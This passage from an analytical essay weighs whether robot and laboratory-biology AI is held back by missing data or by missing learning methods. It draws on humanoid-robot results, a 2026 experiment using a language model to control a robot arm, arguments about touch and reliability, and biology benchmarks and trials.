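Robotics executives disagreed about the result. Tony Zhao, a co-founder of the rival company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, argued that the results prove imitation learning can't generalize. Ensslen's conclusion goes too far, since making beds in houses the robot had never entered requires some generalization. A better criticism is that the robot may only be interpolating within a wider range of recorded examples and may fail outside it.

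Physical Intelligence has evidence of wider transfer. Its π0.7 model folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, and did about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. It also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a new task for it, while a person coached it step by step. Google DeepMind had reported in September 2025 that Gemini Robotics 1.5 transferred skills between different robots. Customers with a particular job still need their own data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service in which they upload recordings and train the model further before using it.

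### A language model takes over a robot arm

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model for tasks such as coding and using computers. Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge (*OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The painting was surprisingly good after five iterations. If a model trained mainly on text, images and code can control a robot, robotics may never have needed its own enormous dataset.

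Astra uses camera images to decide where the gripper should go, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports a test in which Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. But it fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. When Astra tried to control a four-legged robot directly, which required 50 commands a second, it kept the robot going for only five seconds.

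In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) found that Astra selected the right object in 90 percent of attempts, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25 percent of attempts on an easier test. Each attempt cost about \$5 when Astra controlled the movements itself. Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells training data, though this result hardly favors its business.

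The roboticist Xu Huazhe saw a similar division between seeing and handling. *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) reports that his company found Astra could pick up a chopstick, turn it and pass it on, but couldn't stack boxes, fold clothes or use the chopstick to move something. General training had taught it a lot about where things are and what they are for, but much less about how they behave when pushed. This is roughly the result to expect if skill depends on what the training data cover.

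Wang Qian, founder of the Chinese company X Square Robot, doubts that Astra learned even the easier part from general data. *GPT-6能取代具身模型？* (赵, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI and Anthropic had been buying large amounts of robot data since early 2025. Like Betker, he thinks a model's abilities come from its data. In his view, models became good at programming because companies collected programming data, not as an automatic result of becoming good at conversation.

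Wang competes with these companies, so he has an interest in saying that their advantage won't carry over. But if he is right about the purchases, Astra's success is much weaker evidence that models gain robot control just by becoming more generally capable. He does accept that Astra shows the benefit of adding general data to a robot model's pretraining.

### Touch

Rodney Brooks, who led robotics research at MIT and has founded several robot companies, thinks the industry is collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that video of hands can't teach dexterity because it leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its hairless skin, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. They detect pressure, stretching and the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip.

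In his most vivid example, an experiment in Sweden, a woman picked a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long. She had lost only part of her sense of touch, and could still see, move and feel the forces in her muscles.

Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labeling and language models all succeeded with data in forms that people had already developed for storing and transmitting sound, pictures and words. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. He also doubts that today's methods learn the right thing, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas a typical robot model maps what it senses directly to an action. His argument gives some support to both sides, since robots may need both a new kind of data and a different learning method.

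Robots without a sense of touch have done better than the argument might suggest. π0.7's inputs are camera images and joint positions, yet it can peel vegetables and operate an espresso machine. Brooks cites a list of household challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, and in December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported solving a series of such tasks after additional training. Vision and practice can make up for some missing touch, since the woman with numb fingertips eventually lit her match.

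That doesn't refute Brooks, whose standard is general human dexterity. Engineers often choose tasks that a gripper can manage by sight. Figure has added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips, but an app that films people at home can't record what their fingers feel. If touch is essential, Figure's large collection of human recordings may be much less valuable than its size suggests.

### Hardware, speed and reliability

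Some of the lag may come from hardware rather than learning. Motors wear out, batteries run down, and jointed fingers break more easily than simple grippers. Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* reports that Karol Hausman and Tobias Springenberg of Physical Intelligence nevertheless think a lack of intelligence has held robots back more than hardware has. An example from 2008 supports their view. A Stanford robot called PR1 tidied a living room while a person steered it remotely, so a machine of that time could physically do the job with something intelligent controlling it.

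The same example is a problem for the view that robots simply need more robot data. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours. But she has decades of experience with her own body, and Generalist's human recordings are meant to give robots a substitute for that experience.

Reliability is probably a larger part of the explanation. If each of 14 toys is equally likely to cause a failure, a robot that puts them all away 40 percent of the time must succeed with each toy about 93.7 percent of the time, since

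$$0.40^{1/14}\approx0.937$$

The robot already handles most toys correctly, but to finish the whole job 99 percent of the time, it would need a success rate of 99.93 percent per toy, which means cutting its failures about ninetyfold. A robot also can't undo a mistake like dropping a glass, whereas a chatbot's user can reject a bad answer and ask again.

Sunday Robotics reports that its robot folded garments successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1 percent. Figure's towel result implies a success rate of about 89 percent per towel, if failures were independent. The tests differed in other ways, but together with GEN-1's results they suggest that developers can often get either high reliability on a practiced task or moderate success in a new place, but have more trouble getting both.

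Physical production would also slow the spread of a sudden advance. The robot maker Figure says it can now build one robot an hour, or fewer than 9,000 a year. A software update could improve existing robots immediately, but even with a perfect learning algorithm, wider use would require building more robots.

### Laboratory biology

Biology, by contrast, has a large collection of data. Since 1971, biologists have deposited the shapes of proteins in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 structures by 2020. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from this archive to predict protein shapes. On the hardest targets in a regular competition, its median score rose from just under 60 out of 100 in 2018 to 87 in 2020. The archive grew only a little in those two years, so most of the improvement must have come from the redesigned system, although no design could have replaced the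 fifty years of measurements.

Much laboratory skill has never been written down. A protocol might call for mixing cells gently, but an experienced technician knows what mixing too roughly looks like. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covered practical problems of this kind, using questions that specialists considered hard to answer from the internet. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. Evidently more of this knowledge is written down, or can be inferred from written sources, than the specialists expected.

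Language models' ability to answer questions didn't translate easily into success at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 beginners attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks. Of those with access to language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The group with models did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent, but that difference could be chance. The models were from mid-2025, and few beginners in either group finished, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, but it does show that beginners with good written advice still had a lot of practical skill to learn.

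Experiments are also slow. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so an experiment might take a week. If each round depends on the last, that allows 52 rounds a year. Automation helps by running many experiments at the same time. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed over 36,000 reactions in six rounds and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. A better learner would still have had to wait for each round to finish. Running many experiments at once works much less well for studies of aging in mice than for reactions that fit on a small plate.

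### What each side should expect next

On the view that accumulated knowledge is the limit, robots should succeed steadily more often in unfamiliar homes as recordings become longer and more varied. They should improve at tasks that depend on touch only after someone records touch data, and a general model that gets much better at mathematics should get only slightly better at folding clothes. If Figure multiplied its human data by ten and its robots still succeeded about half the time, that would be evidence against this view.

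Those who think an algorithm is missing should expect the curves to flatten well short of human reliability. A new learner should then do better with a few thousand hours of experience, as a child does, and learn to use an unfamiliar body within hours. Such a system would be strong evidence for Byrnes if it had not first been trained on half a million hours of recordings. On the scale view, larger versions of present models will keep improving at physical tasks without a change in method.

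OpenAI could help settle the question by training two versions of a model like Astra, one with robot data and one without. Robotics companies could also repeat Patel and Han's experiment with robot models and recordings.

A test from November 2026 could help separate learning from prior knowledge. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a language model controls a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practices each task five times, keeps only its own notes and code, and then faces ten new scenes. If testers also scored models without practice, they could measure how much each one learned from it. If later models started out better but gained no more from practice, they would mainly know more. Much larger gains from the same five attempts would mean they were better at learning.
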